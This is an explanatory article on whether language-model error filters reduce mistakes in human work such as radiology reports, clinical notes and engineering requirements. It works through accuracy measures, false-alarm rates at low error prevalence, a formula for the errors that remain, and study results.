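# Can AI Filters Catch Errors in Human Work, and Why Extra Automated Checks Often Leave Error Rates Unchanged

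## What is an AI filter, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI filter is an automated check that reads a person's work and flags suspected errors, leaving the correction to a person. Each flag marks one piece of work as possibly wrong. Most recent filters run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hospitals use filters to check clinical notes and scan reports, software teams to check code, publishers to check manuscripts, and law firms to check court filings. People generally install a filter so that fewer mistakes get through, but a filter can find many mistakes without reducing the number that get through.

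A radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, described a small bone fragment beside a patient's left little finger, then placed it beside the right one in the conclusion of the same report. Another report gave the size of a liver lesion as 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the conclusion. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, caught both errors with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that had the text of the reports but not the scans. They gave it definitions of five kinds of error and six example reports, and asked it to name the kind of error it suspected and explain why. They then ran it on the unreviewed versions of 800 real emergency reports. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists judged 117 of those flags to be right. Many of the serious false alarms were recommendations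 to add a trivial observation to the conclusion, and acting on 17 of the 90 wrong flags would still have improved the report.

The study used old reports, so nobody acted on these flags. In a working hospital, the benefit of 117 correct warnings would depend partly on where the filter is placed in the workflow.

### Where the filter sits

At Union Hospital in Wuhan, a program called RadCLARE checks radiology reports for errors in the background. Pan, Lou and colleagues (*RadCLARE*, 2025) built it from a small, older type of language model and trained it on 1.4 million radiology reports. A radiologist writes and submits a report as usual, and the program checks it within a few seconds, showing a pop-up only if it detects a possible error. The radiologist decides what to change. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) places this kind of tool in a class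 that one proposed scheme for sorting clinical AI calls "background AI systems", which check for errors while clinicians keep the final say.

A second reader judges every item, including the clean ones, much as a senior doctor reviews a junior's reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's model Qwen3 in this role on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and seniors had reviewed them as usual. Two senior radiologists then checked them again and found errors in 4,431 (4.6%). Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports and passed 99% of the clean ones. These are very good results, but they cover only errors that a reader can spot in the text itself. A text-only filter cannot detect a tumour that the radiologist overlooked, because the report is consistent without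 it.

Some filters are gates, which stop work until someone answers the flag. Hospital software had these long before language models. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes passive alerts, which a prescriber can ignore, from soft stops, which a prescriber can close without deciding anything, and hard stops, which require a response before the prescriber can move on. Some hard stops require more than a click; *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of having to consult a pharmacist or specialist first. A gate makes it harder to leave a flag unanswered, but the delay it causes can do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of prescribing alerts, cites a near-hard stop that delayed patients' treatment by clinically important amounts. Designers can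 also combine different types of alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kenyan clinic tool that lets clinicians ignore a yellow warning but requires them to acknowledge a red one.

Triage differs from the other kinds of filter because a triage tool decides what people look at in the first place. *Product Classification*, the US Food and Drug Administration's catalogue of medical device types, lists software that picks out urgent scans so that specialists can review them sooner. Other triage tools remove items from the queue altogether. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, give the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, under which a patient who passes a simple bedside check does not need an X-ray. They point out that triage aims to reduce the use of tests that cost more or are harder on the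 patient, not to make diagnosis more accurate. If a triage tool clears a faulty item and nobody looks at it again, the error stays. So a team that installs one to reduce errors is probably using the wrong tool, unless people use the time they save to check the remaining items more carefully.

The other three arrangements are closer to what Bossuyt and colleagues call "add-on" tests, which come after the existing checks and can catch what those checks missed, possibly with more false alarms. They advise judging any new test by how it changes the accuracy of the whole pathway, including the people in it, and not only by the test's own sensitivity and specificity.

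### The accuracy measures

Those two terms, and the others that studies of filters use, come from one small table. Pan and colleagues had radiologists check 1,000 finished reports by hand and compared the results with RadCLARE's flags.

| | Error present | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 437 | 58 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 69 | 436 | 505 |
| Total | 506 | 494 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the filter flags, here 437 of 506, or 86.4%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 69 of 506, or 13.6%, so the two always add up to 100%. Specificity is the share of error-free items that the filter leaves unflagged, 436 of 494, or 88.3%. Prevalence is the share of items that contain an error before the filter runs, 506 of 1,000, or 50.6%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that point to a real error, 437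 of 495, which is coincidentally also 88.3%.

Precision matters to a radiologist who gets a pop-up because it is the chance that the warning is worth their time. It is also the measure that varies most from one setting to another, because it depends on prevalence. Where 1% of reports contain an error, a sensitive filter with 90% specificity raises about ten false alarms for every real error, as *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* notes. Half the reports in the Wuhan sample were faulty, a much higher rate. The sample also seems unrepresentative of Wuhan's own reports, since Pan and colleagues put the error rate at 4.19% across all 571,264 reports from the same twelve months, which is hard to reconcile with 506 errors in a random draw of 1,000.

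Some studies report only part of the table. The Guangzhou check of 800 reports gives the top row (117 real errors and 90 false alarms, for a precision of 56.5%) but no count of the errors the model missed. Shen and colleagues divide 117 by 800 to get an error rate of 14.6%, which assumes the model missed no errors. The true rate is therefore at least 14.6%, and the model's sensitivity on real reports is unknown.

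### Three kinds of success

Detection is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers plant errors in clean documents, or label real ones by hand, and count how many the filter flags. In one test, Shen and colleagues planted 64 errors across 50 of 100 reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 54 of them, a sensitivity of 84.4%, with a precision of 91.5%. On real reports, as noted above, precision was 56.5%.

A decent score can mislead even as a measure of detection. Many papers rank models by F1, a kind of average of sensitivity and precision. If half the notes in a test contain an error, a program that flags every note has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67, even though its flags do nothing to separate faulty notes from clean ones. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested for this problem with pairs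 of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, only one of which contains an error. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the faulty note and clears the clean one, so guessing by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right. Of 15 models, 13 did worse than chance, despite F1 scores that would normally count as moderate. Often the model cited the right sentence in the faulty note as its evidence, then gave the clean note the same verdict. These models had at most 70 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and the result may not apply to the strongest ones. For any model, though, the share of pairs it gets right can't exceed the lower of its sensitivity and its specificity, so a filter that catches 95% of errors but clears only 20% of clean notes gets at most 20% of pairs right.

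Rated quality is a different measure, in which experts read the finished work, ideally without knowing who had help, and say whether it is better. This is closer to what a hospital wants, but it can still go wrong. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested it at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, drafted a care plan, and received comments from a language model, after which they could revise the plan. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans.

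But physicians at the clinic had also examined every patient independently. They compared the two versions of each plan, without knowing which was which, and saw little or no improvement. The laboratory test results were also mixed. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that would have come back negative. They did not detect a significantly larger share of the patients who had one of the three conditions.

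The most likely explanation is that someone reading a note afterwards can judge whether it is coherent, but cannot see what the health worker failed to ask or notice. A language model reading the same note has the same limitation, so it can help make a plan more coherent on paper while the plan remains wrong for the patient. The health workers overwhelmingly said that the feedback was helpful, which suggests that user satisfaction is even weaker evidence.

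An AI filter should ultimately be judged by whether fewer errors remain in the work or fewer people come to harm. These two outcomes are not quite the same. The Kano study could measure only errors in plans because, for ethical reasons, on-site physicians treated every patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial of the Kenyan tool by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, also measured harm. It found better-rated notes but no significant change in how often treatment failed.

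In Wuhan, the error rate in finished reports fell from 4.19% in the year before RadCLARE to 0.85% in the sixteen months after. Nearly all of the drop was in spelling errors, which fell from 4.13% to 0.87%. Confusions of left and right, which could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side, fell from 0.06% to 0.02%. Pan and colleagues could not review 1.4 million reports by hand, so the counts presumably come from the program itself. If so, both figures leave out any error it cannot recognise. The drop is probably real for the errors RadCLARE can detect, but the figures don't show whether other errors became less common.

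### Counting the errors that remain

*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* makes the general point for medicine: a more accurate test benefits patients only if it changes diagnoses and treatment. The same goes for filters, and it is possible to write the steps down. Suppose people leave *e* errors per 1,000 items. The filter flags a share *s* of them, which is its sensitivity. People read a share *v* of those flags, and correctly fix a share *c* of the errors they have read about. Meanwhile some flags are wrong, and by accepting them people introduce *n* new errors per 1,000 items. The number of errors remaining per 1,000 is then

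*e*(1 − *svc*) + *n*

If *e* = 50, *s* = 0.8, *v* = 0.6, *c* = 0.9 and *n* = 4, the filter flags 40 of the 50 errors. People read 24 of those flags and fix 21.6 of the errors, leaving 28.4. The 4 new errors bring the total to 32.4. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any study.

That assumes people work as carefully as they did before. If they relax a little because they know a filter will check their work, and *e* rises from 50 to 60, then 38.1 errors remain. That is only about 24% fewer than the 50 people left on their own, even though the filter finds 80% of errors. If *e* rose to 81, as many errors would remain as without the filter.

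The formula also gives some idea of which improvements would help most. With *e* still at 60, switching to a much better model, one that catches 99% of errors, lowers the remainder from 38.1 to 31.9. Keeping the old model but getting people to read 90% of the flags instead of 60% lowers it to 25.1. Other starting numbers could reverse this result, but sensitivity is only one factor in a product, and it is the one that most studies measure.

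Real values for the other terms are scarce and not encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Clinicians may override an alert without reading it, or read it and rightly reject it, so the override rate doesn't measure *v* directly, but it is a reason not to assume that *v* is close to 1. The value of *n* is not always small, either. In Kano, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move a health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. Abaluck and colleagues found that the health workers followed about a third of the advice and were only slightly better than chance at picking the parts that brought them closer to the physician. New errors may therefore have cancelled out most of the corrections to tests and prescriptions.

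Even *s* is uncertain. It should be the filter's sensitivity to the errors people actually leave behind, but a test on planted errors may overestimate it if the filter misses the same errors that people miss.

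## How many errors do language models catch, and which do they miss?

Across many tests, researchers report that language models miss from about 1% to more than 60% of errors. The choice of model explains part of that range. Much of the rest comes from what the researchers counted as an error, where they got the errors, and how they told the model to look for them.

Many later papers compare their results with a 2024 test by Gertz and colleagues, who collected 200 radiology reports from one institution, planted 150 errors in 100 of them, and gave the reports to six radiologists and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The errors included missing or wrongly inserted words, misspellings, and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 found 124 of the errors and missed 17.3%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024).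 Senior radiologists missed 10.7% and attending physicians missed 20.0%. So a general-purpose model could already proofread about as well as a specialist, at least when the errors were planted.

### A test on 95,582 real reports

Wang and colleagues tested models on real errors made by radiologists. They tried five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a random sample of 10,000 of the Kunming hospital's 95,582 reports, then ran the best one, Qwen3, on the full set. Of the full set, 4,431 reports (4.6%) contained errors. With the 99% sensitivity already reported, Qwen3 missed roughly 45 of these, and its precision of 0.90 means it raised roughly 490 false alarms. On another 44,839 reports from a second hospital, its balanced accuracy (the average share it got right across the error categories and the clean reports) was 94%, compared with 98% at the first.

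The study also compared Qwen3 with three radiologists. Each had to find the errors in 300 faulty reports and assign every error to one of five categories. Qwen3 got 320 of the 335 errors right (96%). The radiologist with ten years of experience got 223 right (67%), the one with six years got 178 (53%), and the one with three years got 152 (45%). The radiologists took about a minute per report, while Qwen3 took six seconds.

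The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. An error counted as caught only if the reader chose the right category, so a radiologist who noticed a wrong "left" but labelled it a contradiction got no credit. The radiologists had practised on only five reports and worked without the scans and patient histories they would normally have. All 300 reports contained an error, so the comparison shows little about false alarms.

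The answer key is another reason for some caution. Two senior radiologists labelled every report separately, then settled their differences. Their initial agreement on which reports were faulty was 79%, on a measure equivalent to F1. Qwen3's F1 against the settled key was 0.94, so the model matched the key more closely than the radiologists had initially matched each other. This can happen because discussion removes each person's slips, but the score is remarkable and another team should try to repeat it.

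The most important limit is that the labellers, like the model, saw only the text. The 4.6% is therefore not the hospital's full error rate, and the 1% is not the share of all its errors that Qwen3 would miss.

In a study from Wenzhou, *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with 4,480 reports that radiologists had later changed. They excluded misdiagnoses, disputed reports, and reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again. That left 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test set, but this result applies to only 30% of the original reports. If the model could not have found any errors in the rest, it would have helped with about 27% of the changed reports. That assumption is pessimistic, since some of the disputed reports may not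 have been wrong.

On a smaller set of 200 reports, half of them error-free, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors. Senior radiologists averaged 78%, junior radiologists 80%, doctors from other specialties 66%, and people with no medical training 38%. The way Zhou and colleagues compiled the answer key gave the model a small advantage. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, then language models including DeepSeek-R1 searched for more, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. The key was therefore less likely to include errors that both the junior radiologist and DeepSeek-R1 had missed.

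### Where models did much worse

*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on four faulty versions of each of 256 reports, with a different kind of error in each version. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, missed 33.5% of the 1,024 errors. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, missed 46.0%. Both models missed this many even though the test included no clean reports, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

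DeepSeek-R1 also missed many errors at first in Guangzhou. Before the tests described in the previous section, Shen and colleagues gave five models 200 emergency reports containing 127 planted errors, without any worked examples to guide them. DeepSeek-R1 missed the fewest, at 48.8%, while GPT-4o and a version of Qwen3 each missed 66.9%.

In oncology, by contrast, two models missed far fewer errors than doctors did. *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (Targeted Oncology, 2026) describes a study in which May and colleagues planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2.2% of the errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high missed 12.2%, while oncology specialists missed 52.2% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own machines, missed 64.4%. May and colleagues warned that false positives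 and inappropriate corrections remained a concern.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Source of errors | Model | Missed by the model | Missed by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz, as told by RSNA | Planted | GPT-4 | 17.3% | 10.7% (senior), 20.0% (attending) |
| Wang and colleagues | Real, visible in the text | Qwen3 | About 1% of faulty reports | Not comparable |
| Zhou and colleagues, 200 reports | Real, visible in the text | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% (junior), 22% (senior) |
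| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues | Planted | GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues, no examples | Planted | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% | 27% to 64% |
| Shen and colleagues, six examples | Planted | DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 6% to 48% |
| Targeted Oncology | Planted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 52.2% |

The two Guangzhou rows show how much the instructions matter, because the model and the 64 errors were the same and only the six example reports were new. Omissions changed the most. DeepSeek-R1 found 3 of 12 without the examples and all 12 with them. Six reports are too few to teach a model much medicine, so they probably showed it what the researchers meant by an omission, such as a lesion that appears in the findings but not in the conclusion. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues used a bare prompt without examples and acknowledge that better instructions might have raised their scores.

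The miss rate also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues gave eight models the same carefully developed prompt, and the false-negative rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 35% for GPT-4. But a model's name is a poor guide to how it will perform on a different task. Versions of Qwen3 missed two thirds of the planted errors in Guangzhou and about 1% of the faulty reports in Kunming, although both sets were Chinese radiology reports. The prompts, model versions and mix of errors differed, and the two papers don't give enough information to tell which difference mattered most.

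Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, because a planted error is a definite change to a correct text, while a real one may be a loose phrase that two doctors would judge differently. Some results fit this. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues had planted in English reports and 83% of the real ones in the set of 200, though the languages also differed. False alarms also seem to be more common on real text. Shen and colleagues counted 5 per 100 reports in their planted test with six examples, and about 11 per 100 (90 in 800) on real reports.

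In the Kunming test, unlike the others, labellers had read every report. A test on real reports cannot give a false-negative rate unless people also read the reports that the models did not flag. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a test in New York in which two models had to agree before flagging a report. They flagged 606 of 55,339 reports. Radiologists checked 200 of those and unanimously confirmed errors in 99. Nobody read the 54,733 reports that the models did not flag.

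The oncology result probably has more to do with the documents. A cancer patient's discharge summary can contain a diagnosis, a chemotherapy regimen and many laboratory values, and an error may be a single number that doesn't match another a page earlier. A program can compare these numbers without getting tired, as people do. The same Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when the error was a wrong medical conclusion in a short note. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, it judged only 54.7% of notes correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

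### Telling a wrong note from its correct twin

Notes of that kind allow a stricter test, because each wrong note can be paired with a correct version of the same case. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for *MedErrBench* from medical exam questions. For each question, they used a language model to write up the case twice, once with the correct answer and once with a plausible wrong one. Clinicians checked the results.

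Zhang and Beheshti ran 15 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of paired notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. They showed each model one note at a time, without the other note in its pair. Thirteen of the 15 models judged both notes in a pair correctly less often than random guessing would.

The comparison with a coin is harsher than it sounds. A coin decides each note separately, so it gets both notes right 25% of the time and both exactly backwards another 25%. A language model usually gives two nearly identical notes the same verdict, which makes both outcomes rarer. For any set of pairs, the figures are linked:

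share both right − share both backwards = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Llama 3.1-70B caught 63.6% of errors and cleared 51.4% of clean notes. These rates add up to 115%, and the 15 points above 100% equal the share of pairs in which it got both notes right minus the share in which it got both wrong. It got both right in 20.0% of pairs, which implies that it got both wrong in only about 5%. It therefore did better than chance, but it was still useless as a filter because it would have flagged almost half of the clean notes.

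The weakest models flagged nearly every note. As the previous section showed, flagging every note gives an F1 of 2/3 when half the notes are faulty, but gets no pairs right. On the largest of the four sets, the three models with the highest F1 (all above 0.65) had the three lowest pair scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%, so a hospital that chose its filter by F1 would have picked one of these three.

Zhang and Beheshti also tried a prompt that told the models to answer "no error" when in doubt, but it did not solve the problem. Seven of the 15 models switched from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one set, and at least 13 scored worse than a coin flip under either prompt. Medical training helped more. Google's Gemma 3-27B got 10.2% of pairs right, while MedGemma 27B, its medical counterpart of the same size, got 23.1%.

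None of the 15 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Zhang and Beheshti ran GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, on one of the sets, where it got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* tested the full-size GPT-5, from August 2025, on single notes rather than pairs. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 judged 66.9% of 925 notes correctly, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same. The researchers then used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt. In each round, GPT-5 judged a batch of practice notes, and a second model rewrote the prompt using GPT-5's mistakes, the faulty sentences and their corrections. GEPA kept the versions that did best on other notes. After many rounds, GPT-5 reached 78.5%. Two doctors who had taken the same test scored 71.6% and 79.6%.

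Most of those notes came from exam questions, which may resemble material that GPT-5 had seen in training. The other 328 were real notes from University of Washington hospitals with errors planted in them. GPT-5 scored 57.6% on these with the standard prompt and 72.9% with the improved one. The two doctors scored 76.0% and 77.2%, slightly higher than GPT-5's better result.

### Engineering requirements

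In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a harder task outside medicine. Engineers begin a project by writing requirements, which state what a system must do, and a faulty requirement can be very expensive to fix once people have built the system. Three of the researchers agreed on what was wrong with each of 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, using criteria from a professional handbook, such as whether a requirement is unambiguous, complete and necessary. The team then asked ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI to do the same, 100 times each.

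Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, missed a median of 67% of the problems and wrongly flagged 11% of the points that were fine. It judged 117 points, about 30 of them real problems, so a typical run had 20 misses and 10 false alarms. With the same prompt and text, the share of problems it missed ranged from half in its best run to 87% in its worst.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 missed 53% of the problems, while GPT-5.5, released eight months later, missed 70% and raised about as many false alarms. Cruder mistakes were easier to find. On 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes, GPT-5 missed 39% of the problems and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound points.

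These figures come from a bare prompt and were scored against the consensus of three people, on questions where other experts might disagree. Some findings also rest on very few cases. Shefa and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 never detected an unnecessary requirement, but their published rates imply that there was only one to detect. The result is more solid for correctness, meaning whether a requirement faithfully reflects the need behind it. The model typically missed eight of the nine correctness problems.

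### Four kinds of error

Taken together, the tests suggest that a filter's chance of catching an error depends heavily on where the evidence for that error lies.

Contradictions within a text are the easiest errors to catch because the filter needs no outside information. For example, it can notice without medical knowledge that the findings describe a fracture of the left wrist and the conclusion puts it in the right. DeepSeek-R1 caught 96% of the location errors in the main Wenzhou test. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a specialised checker for left–right errors that was 97.4% accurate on 898 reports. Contradictions of meaning are somewhat harder to catch than swapped words or wrong units. In Kunming, Qwen3 found 93% of the reports' logical inconsistencies, but a quarter of its flags for them were wrong.

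Readers can catch other errors only if they know something the text leaves out. One test note describes a person with an overactive enzyme called phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase and gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria. The note is internally consistent, but the correct diagnosis is gout. Ma and colleagues give the example of prescribing heparin to a patient whose illness heparin had caused. They judged that 91% of their English cases required the reader to combine several clues, so knowing the relevant fact is often not enough.

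GPT-4.1 was especially bad at catching descriptions of things that cannot exist. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues changed "calcifications" in one brain scan report to "metal calcifications", which do not exist. Across all three types of scan, GPT-4.1 caught 41% of such errors, compared with 79% of diagnostic inconsistencies. A radiologist would spot these errors at once but would rarely write them, so this failure may matter less in practice than one would expect from the catch rate. Stronger models will probably improve most on errors of this kind, since they have more general knowledge. But even a stronger model will not catch a wrong date of birth unless it can read the patient's record.

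In the radiology tests, an "omission" is usually a finding that appears in one part of the report but is missing from another, which is a sort of contradiction. Qwen3 found 96% of these in Kunming. The text contains no sign of other omissions, such as a tumour that nobody noticed or an allergy that nobody asked about. The large hospital studies excluded these errors, and the paired notes contain only substitutions, so the high scores above are no evidence that filters can find them. A filter that also examines the scan could find some, but it would have to do part of the radiologist's job.

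Language models can also miss text that shouldn't be there. In the 200 Wenzhou reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 10 of 19 wrongly added passages, while the best radiologists found 17. The model sometimes missed normal sentences left over from a template, perhaps because they read well.

Errors of judgement are the hardest to test because the correct answer is also a matter of judgement. Whether a requirement is necessary depends on what the project is for, and whether to operate or wait can depend on the patient. Models can catch clear cases, and GPT-4.1 found 78% of the inappropriate recommendations in its test, such as an urgent scan for a patient whose results were normal. But models failed almost completely on correctness in the requirements study, which suggests that they do much worse when they have to work out what somebody needed.

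Errors of judgement also tend to matter more for patients. *RadCoT* (2026), a paper on error detection in radiology, says that typing and unit errors usually do little direct harm, while wrong diagnostic conclusions can change a patient's care. Even among errors visible in the text, models may be better at catching the less serious ones. Severity made no notable difference to detection in the main Wenzhou test, but in the comparison with doctors, DeepSeek-R1 found 91% of the minor errors and 80% of the clinically significant ones, while senior radiologists found 71% and 81%.

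## Why do accurate filters bury reviewers in false alarms, and what happens then?

A filter that judges 90% of items correctly can still be wrong in eleven of every twelve flags. Suppose it checks 1,000 reports, 10 of which contain an error, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9 of the 10 faulty reports and 10% of the 990 clean ones, which adds 99 false alarms. The reviewer gets 108 flags, and only 9 of them mark a report with an error.

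In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity,

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

The numerator is the share of all items that are faulty and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are clean but flagged. When errors are rare, nearly everything the filter reads is clean, so specificity affects precision far more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity to 99% in the example cuts the false alarms to about 10, so 9 of about 19 flags are real. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead, with specificity still at 90%, means 10 of 109 flags are real.

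With sensitivity fixed at 90%, precision comes out as follows:

| Prevalence | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

In many published tests, about half the documents are faulty, so the reported precision corresponds to the top row, while most working filters operate in the lower rows. RadCLARE's 88% precision in Wuhan is one example. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 24% at the hospital's overall error rate of 4.19%. Qwen3 reached 90% precision in Kunming at a similar error rate only because it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean reports.

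The problem is much older than language models. Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that automatic warnings often have low precision even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Improving the work before it reaches the filter lowers precision further. If better training cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the precision of the filter in the table falls from 32% to 8%, and reviewers will probably conclude that the filter has got worse.

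### A proofreader with three passes

Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to raise precision at a realistic error rate in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026). They took 1,000 real reports from a public database of intensive-care records, with equal numbers of X-rays, ultrasounds, CT scans and MRI scans. They added no errors and left out any report that a physician had already marked as wrong.

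The simplest of the three pipelines gave each report to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with one prompt to look for errors and rule out false alarms. The second pipeline first used a much cheaper model to remove headers, technical notes and patient history, leaving only the findings and the conclusion. The third kept that step but gave o3 two separate prompts, one to list possible errors and one to re-examine them. Physicians then checked every flag, and two radiologists made the final decision.

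| Pipeline | Reports flagged | Real errors | False alarms | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 191 | 12 | 179 | 0.063 | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 164 | 13 | 151 | 0.079 | $6.85 |
| Extraction, detection, separate verification | 88 | 14 | 74 | 0.159 | $5.57 |

The third pipeline more than halved the number of flags and still found every error that the other two had found. The difference between 12 and 14 errors could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the higher precision caused any errors to be missed. It is less clear which step produced the improvement. Kim and colleagues say that the verification prompt examined only 88 candidates, the same number of reports that reached the reviewers. If both figures are right, the verification prompt removed few or none, and the gain came from having o3 look for errors without also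 having to rule them out.

Many false alarms came from reading words too literally. One report described cancer in the pelvic bones but no masses in the soft tissue of the pelvis, which the first two pipelines treated as a contradiction and the third did not. In a sample of 30 of the third pipeline's remaining false alarms, 16 were about acceptable wording and 13 were about conflicts that the text did not support. Kim and colleagues also counted typing errors and anything they could not confirm from the scans as false alarms, so precision would be somewhat higher for a hospital that wants to catch typing errors.

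As in the New York test, nobody read the unflagged reports, so the count of 14 errors is a minimum that excludes any all three pipelines missed. If they missed few, specificity rose from roughly 82% to 92%. This fits the table above. At a prevalence near 1%, a specificity of 92% still leaves about five false alarms for each real error.

Reducing false alarms matters more than the price of the model, because almost all the money pays for reading. At the American radiologists' pay that Kim and colleagues assume, a minute of reading costs $4.74. If each flag takes a minute, the hospital spends about $76 for every error found with the first pipeline and about $30 with the third. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the false alarms that remain after the third pipeline are harder to dismiss than a mismatched date in a header. The saving also depends on the model, since precision fell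 back to 0.081 when the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether one real error in six flags is good enough depends on what a missed error costs. Let a miss cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*, and suppose the filter puts the chance that an item contains an error at *P*. Leaving the item unflagged has an expected cost of *P* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F*. The filter should therefore flag the item whenever

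*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an error does 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with at least a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being an error. Many of the flags it should raise are therefore probably wrong. Low precision doesn't prove that the filter is badly set, and a hospital might reasonably accept 74 false alarms to catch 14 errors if some of those errors could lead to the wrong operation.

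In practice, few teams know *M* or *F*, and the probabilities that language models give are often unreliable. Many filters have no numerical threshold, only an instruction in the prompt about how sure to be. Teams mostly adjust how strict the filter is by trial and error, as the developers of the Kenyan clinic tool did with its warnings.

A filter's threshold can also move without a change to its instruction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check 19 restaurant recommendations, such as a French restaurant in Nashville that had to be cheap and have good food and service. Each came in a correct version and a version that broke one of the customer's criteria. The models saw excerpts from customer reviews, always including one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the explanation attached to the recommendation, from none to a step-by-step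 account of how the assistant had checked every criterion.

Adding a detailed explanation raised the share of good recommendations that the models wrongly rejected from 39% to 60% on average. They caught at least 99% of the bad ones whatever the explanation. With the most elaborate version, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well as before, but had a lower threshold for rejecting one.

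The false alarms in these runs arose partly because the review excerpts did not say which restaurant they described. About 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting good work were that they could not tell which restaurant an excerpt was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate with the most elaborate explanation from 96% to 65%. Even with the names added, the three more susceptible models rejected more good work as the explanations grew. They seem to have counted a criterion as failed whenever no review confirmed it.

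Chen and colleagues also calculate that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed explanation prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That threshold depends on the even split. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are bad, then at the same rates the explanation prevents 0.14 misses and adds about 208 false alarms, and a miss would have to be roughly 1,500 times as harmful.

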